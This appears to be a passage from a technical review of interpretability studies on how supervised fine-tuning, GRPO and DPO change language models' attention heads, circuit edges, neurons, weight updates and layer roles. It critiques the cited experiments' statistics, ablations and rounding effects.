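The AIME scores can't establish that the emergent heads matter for reasoning, which Park and colleagues conclude from the 1.5B results. Each contest has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is one problem, and the drop on the 2025 contest is three. Every AIME score in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which is consistent with the model answering each problem once. If it did, the standard error at 30% accuracy is up to 8 points, or about two and a half problems.

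The emergent heads didn't matter more on the larger tests either. On AMC, which has 83 problems, the 1.5B model got 6 fewer right when the emergent heads were ablated and 11 fewer when the baseline-only heads were. The baseline-only heads also mattered more on GPQA. In the 7B model, ablating the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. The heads seem unlikely to have hindered the model that much, and it's more likely that scores on 30 problems vary a lot. In the undistilled 7B model, ablating one set of heads raised the 2024 score by three problems and lowered the 2025 score by two.

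Setting a few of the TriviaQA heads to zero reduced every score of the 1.5B model to zero, presumably because the model needs those heads for all text. A collapse in scores after ablation therefore doesn't show that a head is specialized for reasoning.

When Park and colleagues ablated about ten of the heads that had emerged in supervised training, scores on AIME, AMC and a third mathematics benchmark fell almost to zero. But the scores they list for the intact model are the baseline's, so they appear to have ablated the heads in the model as it was before supervised training. If so, the baseline already depended on these heads, and training did not create their role.

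Zeroing randomly chosen heads would show how much of the damage comes from removing any heads at all. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), zeroing selected heads reduced accuracy on step-by-step problems from 65.6% to 0%, but zeroing random heads also reduced it to 37.5%. Park and colleagues report no test on random heads. They did try a gentler method, replacing head outputs with an average, on five emergent heads and five baseline heads in the distilled 1.5B model. Both sets lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. They attribute the lack of a difference to how hard it is to define a suitable average for such varied problems, and chose zeroing partly for that reason. The two sets would also have the same effect if the emergent heads were no more important than the others.

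They also scaled the heads that had emerged under GRPO on GSM8K up and down in the baseline model. Halving the heads' outputs lowered the AIME score from 13.3 to 3.3 and raised the score on the third benchmark from 56 to 63. Increasing the outputs by 30% also lowered the AIME score to 3.3 and raised the third benchmark score to 60. Both changes moved each score in the same direction, but they should have had opposite effects if these heads carried a skill needed for one contest.

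### The models did not read the same text

EAP-IG needs an original, or "clean", prompt and an altered one. For the baseline, the clean prompt was a problem followed by the opening of a typical baseline answer, such as "To determine the". The altered prompt instead had the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Park and colleagues swapped the two openings for the reasoning models.

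This makes the baseline's circuit and the trained model's circuit hard to compare. A head that helps continue informal, self-questioning text could enter the reasoning circuit because of the text alone, even if training hadn't changed the head or anything around it. One of their own examples shows how much the prompt matters. They built two AIME circuits for the same distilled 7B model, one from an answer without the marker that normally opens its reasoning. That circuit had many more heads, even though no training took place in between.

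Running both models on both pairs of texts would separate these effects. If a head appears only in the trained model, whichever text is clean, training is probably the reason. The fixed cutoff is easier to deal with, because Park and colleagues already calculated each head's share of the total importance in each model, and an effective number of heads can be calculated from those shares alone. They used the shares only to map which heads had gained or lost importance.

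### Switching explicit reasoning off

Some models, such as Qwen3-8B, can answer with or without written reasoning. Qwen3-8B's chat template switches reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to the answer. Park and colleagues found no heads that were active only with reasoning on. Switching reasoning off brought many more heads into the circuit, which they interpret as a broad and less efficient attempt to compensate.

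With reasoning off, ablating some of the extra heads raised the score on each AIME contest by two problems, from 30.0 to 36.6 and from 13.3 to 20.0. It also raised the GPQA score by 4.5 points and lowered the AMC score by 6 points (five problems). When the model had up to 64 attempts per problem, the intact version did slightly better. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra heads help the model explore different solutions. The changes are again small, and only ablating the same heads with reasoning on would show whether they compensate for anything.

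The empty block is a simpler explanation for some of the extra heads. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, identified a small set of heads in Qwen3 models that attend to this block and keep the model from reasoning at length. These heads have a role only when the block is present, so they could join the circuit without making up for any lost ability. Since the set is small, it probably doesn't account for all the extra heads.

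Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models with GRPO while reasoning was switched off. The 8B model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, and its answers became longer and more like the ones it writes with reasoning on. The change passed through the same small set of heads. Replacing the trained model's activations with the original model's, only along eight directions per layer that distinguish the two modes, removed 75% of the improvement. Scaling up the weight changes from GRPO raised accuracy to as much as 72%, still below the 74% that the original model achieves with reasoning on.

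Most of the gain therefore came from a behavior the model already had. This is evidence against a large new circuit, but the case is unusual because Qwen3 had already been trained to reason at length, and GRPO only had to weaken the effect of a switch.

### Does supervised training change more than reinforcement learning?

Other methods support the contrast in "Thinking Sparks!", although the paper's own ablations don't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of each of two base models on the same data, one with supervised training and the other with reinforcement learning. They compared each copy with its base model using crosscoders, which find directions in the activations of two or more models at once. Most directions were common to the base and trained models. Supervised training quickly added many directions specific to the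 trained model, while reinforcement learning made fewer and more gradual changes.

Supervised training and reinforcement learning also had different side effects on other tasks. In Qwen2.5 7B, supervised training raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 40% to 69%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 71%. But the score on everyday-knowledge questions fell from 78% to 30% after supervised training, and only to 76% after reinforcement learning. Some of what supervised training changes may therefore have little to do with reasoning, possibly including some of the heads it adds.

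*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to turn a base model into a reasoning model by adding vectors to its activations. Each vector corresponds to one kind of reasoning step, and the researchers added it where a reasoning model would take that kind of step. This recovered much more of the difference between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning than when it was distilled. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, and that distillation also changes the mechanisms.

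Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's answers without improving what the model represents about them. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed the 1B version of OLMo 2 through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint, they trained simple probes to detect mistakes they had planted in solutions. The probes' accuracy stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. But the model's own accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the study is weak evidence about training that produces large gains.

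### Reinforcement learning makes edge strengths more even

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, by Zhang, Hao and colleagues, directly addresses how evenly a model uses its components, which none of the results above shows. The researchers studied four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair was a fine-tuned model and a version of it with further training, which was GRPO in two pairs, PPO in one and DPO in one. The models solved problems from three mathematics benchmarks, and the researchers kept those that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length.

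The nodes in this study are whole attention and MLP blocks. Zhang and colleagues used edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of removing each edge, using only the first part of each answer. Their three summary measures include intensity and kurtosis. Intensity is the average absolute strength of all edges, so it can rise because more edges are active or because the same edges are stronger. Kurtosis is high when a few edges dominate, and it doesn't change if every edge becomes stronger by the same factor.

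For the third number, Zhang and colleagues sorted the edges into bins by strength and calculated the entropy of the bins, not the entropy of each component's share of the total. This entropy is high when edges have many different strengths. If all edges were equally strong, they would fall into one bin and the entropy would be zero, even though the computation would be spread as evenly as possible. A higher value is therefore not evidence of spreading.

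The table gives results on the MATH benchmark, measured on the start of each answer, up to a tenth of the average answer length.

| Model | Further training | Intensity (× 10⁻³) | Entropy of bins | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 1.10 to 1.31 | 0.172 to 0.247 | 357 to 223 |
| Mistral | PPO | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.141 to 0.209 | 451 to 307 |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.111 to 0.196 | 1,270 to 920 |
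| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 0.70 to 0.69 | 0.160 to 0.134 | 544 to 483 |

In DeepSeek-Math, average edge strength rose by 19%, the entropy of the bins rose by 44% and kurtosis fell by 38%, from 357 to 223. If a few edges were equally strong and the others did nothing, a kurtosis of 357 would mean that about 1 edge in 360 was active, and 223 would mean about 1 in 230. By this measure, the computation became more evenly spread but remained very concentrated.

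Most of the other results for online reinforcement learning are in the same direction. The exceptions are mainly at short answer lengths, though DeepSeek-Math's intensity fell slightly on one benchmark at three of the four lengths tested.

DPO had weaker and less consistent effects. Intensity hardly changed, and the entropy of the bins rose in some tests and fell in others. Kurtosis fell in every test, but by only 9 to 18%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that online reinforcement learning activates little-used connections by exposing a model to many of its own attempts, while DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. This is plausible, but only one pair of models tested DPO, with a different starting model and different data. Training copies of the same model with each method would test the explanation better.

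Zhang and colleagues did test part of it by running online reinforcement learning on a 3B model at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model's attempts more random. At the lower temperature, intensity rose further, kurtosis fell further and accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2%. At the higher one, the internal changes were smaller and accuracy reached only 36.5%. They take this as support for the view that the internal changes cause the improvement. But temperature also affects how well the model learns, so better learning could have caused both the larger internal changes and the higher accuracy.

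Each model also read its own answer to each problem, so some of the difference may come from the text. Zhang and colleagues say that supervised training concentrates activity on a few edges, but they can't show this because their comparisons start from fine-tuned models and include no base models. Because the study counts a block with 32 heads as one node, it provides no evidence about whether a chat model uses more heads than its base model.

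### A replication that starts from a base model

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, repeated the measurements with Qwen2.5-7B, this time starting from the pretrained model. They trained it with two versions of GRPO, each with and without an extra term in the objective, and tested the four resulting models on mathematics, code and logic. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, intensity was higher and kurtosis was lower than in the base model. On mathematics, kurtosis fell from 359 to between 178 and 206.

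This extends the finding to a real base model and beyond mathematics. But the 12 results are not independent, because all four models share the same starting point, training problems and random seed.

The increase in bin entropy did not replicate. Entropy was higher than in the base model in only 3 of the 12 cases, and in one of those by just 0.005. On mathematics it was 0.271 in the base model, 0.008 after one version of GRPO and 0.142 after the other, although both versions improved the model. The binning may be the reason. If the bins run from zero to the strongest edge, a single very strong edge pushes nearly all the others into the lowest bin, which lowers the entropy.

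Tan and colleagues also object that activity in a component doesn't show that the improvement depends on that component. This objection applies fully to the size of a block's output, but less to edge attributions, which estimate an effect on the model's predictions.

As an alternative, they scaled each of the 56 attention and MLP blocks slightly and measured the effect on the probability of a verified correct answer. For every type of task, many blocks had an effect. They also calculated how far mathematics, code and logic depend on the same blocks, where 100% means identical patterns of dependence. The overlap was 83% in the base model and 80 to 81% after ordinary GRPO, with standard errors of 4 to 5 points. So although GRPO made edge strengths more even, it didn't clearly change how much the tasks relied on the same blocks.

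### How fewer new heads can go with more even use

"Thinking Sparks!" reports that GRPO adds few heads, and the edge studies report that online reinforcement learning spreads activity more evenly. These results are compatible because activity can become more even without new components. Suppose a circuit has one edge with a strength of 6 and four with a strength of 1. Its participation ratio is 2.5. If training doubles the strength of the four weak edges, the ratio rises to 3.8 without adding any components. If training instead adds three edges with a strength of 0.2, just above the cutoff, the ratio rises only to 2.8.

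The studies also make different comparisons. Park and colleagues found fewer new heads after GRPO than after supervised training. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after further training, but did not measure the effect of the earlier supervised stage. So reinforcement learning could add fewer heads than supervised training and still make a model's edges more even than they were before.

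More even edges between blocks also don't imply more even use of heads. *RECAP* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, ranked heads by how strongly they attend back to the image and measured the top heads' share of this attention. The study's own training method concentrated the attention in fewer heads, while GRPO produced no comparable shift. The comparison covers only one kind of attention, and attention weights don't measure effects on the answer, but it is one of the few that measure concentration across heads.

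*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) maps the steps in models' written solutions as a network and finds that reinforcement learning concentrates the reasoning in a few frequently used steps, while supervised training spreads it over many. A model could rely on fewer kinds of step and still use its internal connections more evenly for each.

The OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 checkpoints would allow a more direct test. Researchers could give every checkpoint the same fixed solutions, estimate each head's effect, and calculate an effective number of heads for each problem. Including the base model and the SFT checkpoint would also show whether supervised training concentrates the computation before reinforcement learning spreads it more evenly.

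## Does preference training act through a few parts or many?

DPO had only a weak effect on how evenly models use the edges between blocks, but that measurement counts each MLP block, with its thousands of neurons, as a single unit. At the level of neurons and weights, preference training makes small changes almost everywhere. For toxic language, researchers have good evidence that DPO doesn't work simply by turning down a handful of neurons, but they haven't shown how many of the small changes the new behaviour depends on.

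### What DPO rewards

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the DPO objective can be written as a loss to minimize. With r(y) = log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] for how far training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability, it is

loss = −log σ( β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)] )

The loss depends only on the gap between r(y⁺) and r(y⁻). Before training, both are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training lowers r(y⁺) to −5 and r(y⁻) to −25, the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely than before training, but the loss falls to 0.13 because the gap has grown to 20. A pair also influences training less as its gap grows. At a gap of 20, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is about a quarter of its initial size.

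The loss depends on the probabilities of whole responses, so a large change to one neuron and tiny changes to 100,000 neurons can lower it equally. Standard training methods tend to produce many small changes. Gradient descent moves every weight that affects the loss. Common optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop also divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so weights that affect the loss only slightly move almost as far as weights that affect it a lot. We should therefore expect small changes throughout the network, whatever the task.

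### Does DPO turn down a few toxic neurons?

The best-studied case is detoxification, in which developers train a model to produce fewer insults, slurs and obscenities. In 2024 Lee and colleagues proposed an explanation in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, based largely on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters. Some MLP neurons have output vectors that point toward toxic words. Lee and colleagues argued that DPO leaves these neurons in place but makes small changes in earlier layers that lower the neurons' activations, so the model bypasses them.

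Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. The models had no prior instruction tuning, so the experiment shows the effect of DPO on a base model. They gave the models 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 1. DPO reduced the average score from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25.

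To find the toxic neurons, the researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer's residual stream to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, then selected the 256 neurons whose vectors were closest to the probe's direction. They set these neurons' activations in the base model to their average values in the DPO model. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2% in Gemma. A stricter definition, which required a neuron's vector to decode to at least one toxic word, left 3 to 59 neurons per model. These accounted for 20% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium and 2% or less in the others.

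The toxic neurons therefore explain a modest part of the effect in the model that Lee and colleagues studied most, and very little in two of the three newer models. These results don't show that the effect is widely spread, because Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by the direction of their vectors, not by how much DPO had changed them. A few hundred other neurons could still be responsible for most of the reduction.

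### How opposing shifts leave a small net change

To see what the other neurons do, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron writes in the toxic direction after DPO:

Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · w / |w|

Here mᵢ is the neuron's activation, averaged over the prompts and 20 generated tokens, vᵢ is its vector, and w is the probe's direction. A positive Δᵢ means the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO. The vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between those before and after DPO, so nearly all of the difference comes from the activations.

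Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved away from the toxic direction. The rest moved toward it. A small example shows how this can still reduce toxicity. Suppose 520 neurons each write 0.01 less in the toxic direction and 480 each write 0.01 more:

520 × 0.01 − 480 × 0.01 = 5.2 − 4.8 = 0.4

The neurons' shifts add up to 10 in absolute value, but the net reduction is 0.4. No single neuron accounts for more than 2.5% of that net change. The participation ratio of the shifts is 1,000 for absolute values but only 1.6 for signed values.

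If DPO had moved activations at random, about half of the neurons would have moved in each direction. The observed excess over half is only 2 to 8 percentage points, but it is too large to be chance if the neurons move independently, because Llama alone has about 459,000 of them. However, the size of a neuron's shift had almost no correlation with how closely its vector matched the toxic direction (0.001 to 0.004), and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as largely random. Much of the movement is probably unrelated to toxicity, in which case counting the neurons that moved would greatly overestimate how many DPO needs.

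### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that write less toxicity after DPO into four groups, based on whether a neuron's vector points toward or away from the toxic direction and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. In Llama, each group contains about a quarter of these neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, 90% are in the two groups with negative activations, because most of that model's neurons had slightly negative activations before DPO.

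They report that activations fell in the toxic groups and rose in the anti-toxic groups. This pattern follows from how they defined the groups. If a neuron's vector points toward toxicity and hasn't changed, the neuron can write less toxicity only if its activation falls. The pattern therefore doesn't show that DPO both suppressed toxicity and promoted its opposite.

The patching results are more informative. The researchers added the groups one after another, and the table gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction that each step reproduced.

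| Neurons set to their post-DPO averages | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic vector, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Also anti-toxic vector, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Also toxic vector, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Also anti-toxic vector, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The four groups together come close to DPO's full effect or exceed it, but their effects are not simply additive. In Llama, the first group contains about 61,000 neurons and reproduces 3% of the reduction, no more than the 256 toxic neurons did. The last group is about the same size and appears to contribute 44 points. Adding the groups in a different order would probably change their shares.

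The test is also biased towards a large effect, because it patches only the neurons that moved in the helpful direction. A random change to every activation would move about half of the neurons that way, and patching only those should also make the output less toxic. Yang and colleagues also patched only the neurons that moved in the opposite direction, which made the output more toxic. They report no result for patching both groups together or for a random change of the same size.

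Patching the helpful half also had a surprisingly small effect, about the same as DPO's. In the example with 1,000 neurons, the helpful half alone would reduce toxicity by 5.2, 13 times the net change. If the two halves were nearly as balanced in the real models, patching the helpful half should have had far more effect than DPO. A neuron's projection therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much the neuron affects the text. One reason may be that the projection ignores indirect effects through later layers. Another may be that representing toxicity takes more than one direction. When the researchers used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, 74% of the neurons moved away from toxicity along one and toward it along another.

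In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tested whether small, coordinated shifts across many neurons could reduce toxicity. They changed the activations of 55% of a base model's neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity. This matched DPO in Llama and reduced toxicity further than DPO in the other three models, with some loss of language quality. The experiment shows that a widely spread mechanism is possible, but DPO may not use one, because its own shifts were hardly coordinated. Patching the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, ranked by how much DPO changed their output, would test more directly whether DPO acts through a few neurons or many.

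### Is there a bottleneck in the middle layers?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), a study of whole layers, seems to contradict this picture. It compared Llama 3.2 1B with its instruct version on 80 pairs of responses that human raters had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Chaudhury replaced the base model's activations with the instruct model's, one layer at a time, and measured how much this increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The effect was largest in the middle of the 16 layers and small at both ends.

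Chaudhury calls the tuned model a DPO model in places but describes its training as supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training. It also uses only one pair of models.

The small effect in late layers is also puzzling. Replacing the base model's residual stream with the instruct model's after the last layer, at every token, should make their outputs nearly the same, so the effect there should be close to the whole difference between the two models. If it is small, the models barely differ on these pairs, and the effect in the middle layers is larger than that whole difference. This might happen because mixing two models' activations can disturb later computation. The small late-layer effect would also make sense if the experiment patched only some of the tokens, which is unclear from the description.

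Chaudhury also used a sparse regression to predict the patching effect from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. This is weak evidence for a single bottleneck, because sparse regression tends to keep one of several closely related predictors, and neighbouring layers have very similar activations. The coefficient was also negative, so larger distances at layer 8 went with smaller effects.

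Even if a bottleneck exists, the computation could be spread over many neurons, because the residual stream adds up their outputs. Suppose 50,000 neurons before layer 8 each add 0.0001 in the same direction. Patching one neuron transfers 0.0001, while patching the stream at layer 8 transfers their sum, 5. An engineer could monitor the behaviour along that one direction at layer 8 and still be unable to remove it by editing a few neurons.

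But the two studies differ on which layers matter. In the detoxification experiments, the reduction in toxic output generally grew toward the last layers, though Yang and colleagues note that this may partly result from using a probe trained on the final layer.

### Most stored weights stay the same

We can also measure how widely preference training acts by how many weights it changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each stage of post-training and counted the weights that stayed the same. The paper treats DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning.

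| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | three models, 7B to 70B | 6–15% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% |
| GRPO, applied to a base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| SFT on the model's own filtered answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |
| DPO on text unlike the model's own | Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |

Across the ten models in the main comparison, 68.5 to 96% of the weights didn't change during reinforcement learning or preference training. Nearly every layer and weight matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, except for the normalization weights, which hardly changed.

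The last two rows suggest that the data matters more than the method. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. A penalty for moving away from the starting model made almost no difference in their GRPO runs, where 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

They also repeated a DPO run while freezing every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new model averaged 41.9% over five tests, slightly higher than the original's 40.3%. It also matched the original on 94% of the weights, though much of this match is automatic because the frozen weights had barely moved in the original run. The experiment shows that DPO didn't need to change the frozen weights, but they may still be involved in the new behaviour because they take part in every computation.

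### How much of this is rounding?

The exact percentages depend on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Their own DPO runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight could move in the same direction for about 20 typical steps and still count as unchanged. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the unchanged share fell from 81% to 76% for Tülu 3 8B, and from 81% to 52% for a Mistral model trained with PPO.

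A more basic problem is that developers usually store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually disappears in rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, but at a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, 3 × 10⁻⁶, one step moves it by about 0.000003. In their experiments, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same.

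*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same updates in several number formats while training a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO. A single update changed 99.5% of the weights in a 32-bit format, 2.4% in a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16, 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. Even in BF16, it changed at least one value in over 94% of the weight matrices.

These measurements cover single updates, and small changes can add up if the training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls during PPO training, as expected if small changes add up. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides the clearest test of whole training runs. Models trained in 32-bit precision performed as well as those trained in BF16, but the sparsity disappeared.

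DPO gives the same result. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained Qwen2.5 0.5B with DPO and kept the weights in 32-bit precision. At most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged afterwards. In an earlier set of fine-tuning runs that stored weights in BF16, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding only partly explains why reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged. Using a test suited to BF16, they found that 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared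 with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates toward particular weights, and that rounding hides the smaller updates elsewhere.

Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. Small weights need smaller changes to cross a rounding step, so the same small weights would tend to change visibly in every run. Zhu and colleagues' chance level assumes that every weight in a matrix is equally likely to change. Matching weights by size would show how much of the overlap remains. Either way, most weights stay unchanged more because the updates are small and the storage is coarse than because training acts on only a small part of the network.

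### Updates can be high rank and still have a few strong directions

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes had almost full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. Rank is the number of independent directions a matrix uses. A low rank would mean that training made the same few adjustments throughout a weight matrix, so a nearly full rank seems to indicate a very diffuse change.

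Altaf shows that counting the directions above a strength threshold can't distinguish a diffuse change from one with a few strong directions and many weak ones. In the DPO run on Qwen2.5 0.5B, 96.6% of the possible directions had at least 1% of the strength of the strongest one, close to the 99.6% for random noise. Stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the square of the largest, was 0.053 of its maximum possible value for the DPO update and 0.436 for noise. The strongest direction held 5.8% of the update's total squared strength, compared with 0.6% for noise.

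Altaf repeated the DPO run after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs. The resulting model was at chance on new pairs, while the normal DPO model chose the preferred response 65% of the time. Yet the update from the swapped run had almost the same shape as the normal one, with a stable rank of 0.055, so the concentration of the normal update isn't evidence that the model learned preferences through a few directions. The shape of an update seems to depend mostly on the training process and the text, at least in this small model with fairly weak preference learning.

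Rounding also affects an update's rank. In the released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, the SFT update was 9.8% of the size of the weights, but the DPO update was less than 0.5%. In the DPO update, 39% of the entries were exactly zero, and only 13% of the directions were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce.

### Why few changed weights don't mean a concentrated computation

If 19% of the weights change, as in Tülu 3 8B, and the changes are spread evenly, about 760 of a neuron's 4,096 input weights will change. Almost every neuron and attention head would then compute something slightly different. Even components whose weights stay the same would receive different inputs. In the detoxification experiments, DPO barely altered the neurons' output vectors but shifted activations in every MLP layer.

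Training may also change many weights without changing which components control a behaviour. The SFT stages that Mukherjee and colleagues examined changed 85 to 94% of the weights. But when prompts contradicted facts a model had learned, the same few heads controlled its response before and after instruction tuning. Most of the changed weights may have no noticeable effect on any one task.

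## Does post-training change how early and late layers share the work?

Post-training changes weights at every depth of the network, but a change in one layer may work only if other layers change too. The last third of a post-trained model's layers, for example, may have learned something that works on the output of the base model's earlier layers, or they may depend on a signal that the earlier layers learned to produce during the same training. Researchers can tell these cases apart by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of the other. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, about two-thirds of the late layers' effect depended on changes in the earlier layers, compared with almost none in a model tuned on mathematics.

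### Why a large change in late layers is weak evidence

*Layer by Layer* (Zhao, Ziser and Cohen, 2024) is an early study of how instruction tuning affects layers at different depths. The researchers used LoRA to tune one copy of Llama 2 7B on more than 60 tasks at once and a separate copy on each task. They compared how the models arrange the same prompts internally using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 for identical arrangements. In layers 1 to 9, the multi-task model was often less similar to the single-task copies than the base model was to those copies. In layers 10 to 15 it became very similar to all of them, and stayed fairly similar up to layer 32. The researchers concluded that the early layers hold representations shared among tasks, the middle layers switch to the task at hand and the late layers refine the result.

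By this account, the largest change is in the middle layers. But the researchers studied only one model, and they couldn't identify the middle group on seven tasks they had left out of training. Similar activations also don't show which layers the answer depends on.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base and SFT checkpoints directly and found the largest differences at the end of the network instead. In OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 for most of the 64 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last one. When they fine-tuned the 13B model themselves, the weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

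Activations can change more in late layers even if those layers don't do most of the new computation. The residual stream at the last layer also contains the changes made by all the earlier layers, and late layers may receive larger updates. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested the second explanation. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, activations changed more toward the output. Billa then forced the weights of every layer to move by the same fraction at each step. With next-token prediction as the objective, the slope of change with depth rose from 0.51 to 0.61 in GPT-2 Medium, fell from 0.27 to 0.16 in CodeGen, and fell from 0.13 to 0.00 in Pythia-160m. Unequal updates therefore explain the whole pattern in Pythia-160m and none of it in GPT-2 Medium. These models were small, and the runs did not include instruction tuning.

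The layers that change most are also not the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues added LoRA matrices to one fifth of the layers at a time. In OLMo 2 1B, training only the last fifth gave 13.5% on GSM8K, compared with 19% for all layers. In the 7B model, training only the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input, gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for reinforcement learning. In seven Qwen models, training a single layer recovered most of the gain from training the whole network, and the most useful layers were in the middle.

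These experiments show where training can produce an improvement, but training that updates the whole network may produce it elsewhere. Swapping layers between finished checkpoints tests this more directly. Zhao, Gong and colleagues tried this too, but replacing a fifth of the layers of OLMo 2 13B changed its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, by only 0.001 to 0.003, which is too small to show where the improvement lies.

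### Crossing early and late layers

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, exchanged layers and measured the effect where the two models disagree. Given the question "What is the capital of Egypt?" as plain text, a post-trained model might begin its answer with "The", while its base model might continue with another question, beginning with "What". Zhou lets both models continue the same text, always taking the likeliest token, until they first choose different tokens. At that position,

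Y = logit of the post-trained model's token − logit of the base model's token

Zhou splits each network about 60% of the way through and calculates Y for four combinations. The early layers of either model process the whole text, and the late layers of either model continue from the resulting residual stream. All four combinations use the same final output matrix. The effect of exchanging the late layers can then be measured twice:

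Δ(base) = Y(base early, post-trained late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ(own) = Y(post-trained early, post-trained late) − Y(post-trained early, base late)

C = Δ(own) − Δ(base)

If C is near zero, the late layers' changes work about equally well on either model's early state. If C is positive, they work better after the early layers they were trained with.

| | Late layers' effect after base state | After own state | C |
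|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Its late layers shift the choice of token by more than three logits even when the early state comes from the base model. This may be because the base model already prepares most of what a solution needs. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) supports that explanation. In its ablations of Qwen and Llama models, the same layers were critical for mathematics before and after post-training.

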